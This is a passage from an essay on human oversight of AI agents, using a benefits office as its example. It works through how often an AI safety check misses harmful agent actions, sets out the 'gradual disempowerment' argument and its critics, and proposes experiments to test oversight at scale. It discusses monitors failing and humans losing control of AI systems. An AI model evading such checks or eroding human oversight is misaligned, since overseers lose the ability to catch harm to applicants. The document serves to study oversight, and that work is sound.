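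If the benefits office had an equally good check, it would miss 17% of harmful actions and wrongly block 0.4% of harmless ones, the rate Anthropic found on its staff's ordinary work. It would stop about 33 of the 40 harmful actions a day, along with about 160 harmless ones. If all the blocked actions went to the ten reviewers, each reviewer would have more than 20 minutes per action, and about one in six actions would be harmful. These are much better conditions for human judgement than reviewing 40,000 actions at 6.3 seconds each.

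About seven harmful actions a day would still get through. They would be so rare among the remaining actions that reviewers would have to sample about 17,000 at random for a 95% chance of including one. A good first check therefore makes random sampling less effective at finding what the check missed, and the office would have to rely more on complaints and planted errors.

The larger difficulty is that these checks look for actions such as deleting data or exposing passwords. Wrongly refusing someone rent money breaks no technical rule, and a second system that reads the same misleading payslip may well make the same mistake. The published figures are good evidence that AI can guard a computer against many of an agent's dangerous actions, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can check decisions about people.

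### Many reasonable delegations

So far each office has decided for itself what to delegate to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if most organisations delegate, people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if each delegation makes sense by itself and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

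The argument starts with why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives people influence they seldom notice. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and officials who find a policy cruel can object or work slowly. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do what its citizens want.

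Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken human oversight, because firms that keep it strict will lose business to firms that give it up. They also think AI work may become too fast and complex for people to oversee. Losing human influence in one area then makes it harder to prevent losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect workers.

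Robodebt shows part of this on a small scale. Officials' limited time had restricted how widely they could apply a bad policy, and automation removed that restriction. But a benefits office has no competitors, so the argument from competition applies to it only indirectly, through governments that want to save money.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as people organising, going on strike, suing and voting. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most capable systems arrive, and thinks it could stop or reverse the trend. The end of the Polish profiling system after public criticism is some evidence for his view.

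Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that the same process could weaken their means of resisting. Polish campaigners were able to use courts and newspapers in which people still made the decisions. Much therefore depends on whether the harm becomes obvious while people still have enough power to respond, and one abandoned system isn't enough evidence that it will.

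*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes two further objections. It suggests that people could respond much better later than now, because a gradual problem gives them time to understand it and they would have help from powerful AI. It also warns that refusing to hand over control to AI that shares human aims could be a grave mistake. The first objection is reasonable for delegations that people can reverse, but weaker where an organisation has already lost the staff who could do the work, as the benefits office would after ten years. The second is about whether losing control would be bad, and it depends on knowing that the AI shares human aims.

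### Experiments that would settle the question

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings. An experiment could start with several benefits offices whose agents work on copies of old claims, so that no action reaches a real applicant. The researchers would plant harmful actions, including single bad actions, chains in which each step looks correct, and patterns that appear only across many claims.

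The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to approve consequential actions, to set and revise limits, or to examine what an AI check had flagged. In a fourth group, the AI check would work alone. They would then raise the number of actions per reviewer from 400 a day to 4,000 and 40,000. For each arrangement, the researchers would record how much of the planted harm people or the AI stopped before it took effect, how much they found later, how many harmless actions they blocked, and how much staff time they used.

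People could oversee agents at 40,000 actions per reviewer if some arrangement that included them still stopped most of the harm, and clearly more than the AI check alone. If people stopped adding anything as the number of actions grew, offices would have to give agents fewer powers or accept that people control only the rules, not individual actions.

No experiment of this size could test the claim about whole societies, but researchers could follow many public bodies for years and measure how long a new law or court ruling takes to change the decisions people receive. They could also measure how many cases staff can still decide when the agents are off. If the bodies that delegate most respond as quickly as the others and keep that ability, the claim of Kulveit and colleagues would look much less likely. If they respond more slowly each year, even though every delegation passed its own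 tests, that would be the first direct evidence for the claim.
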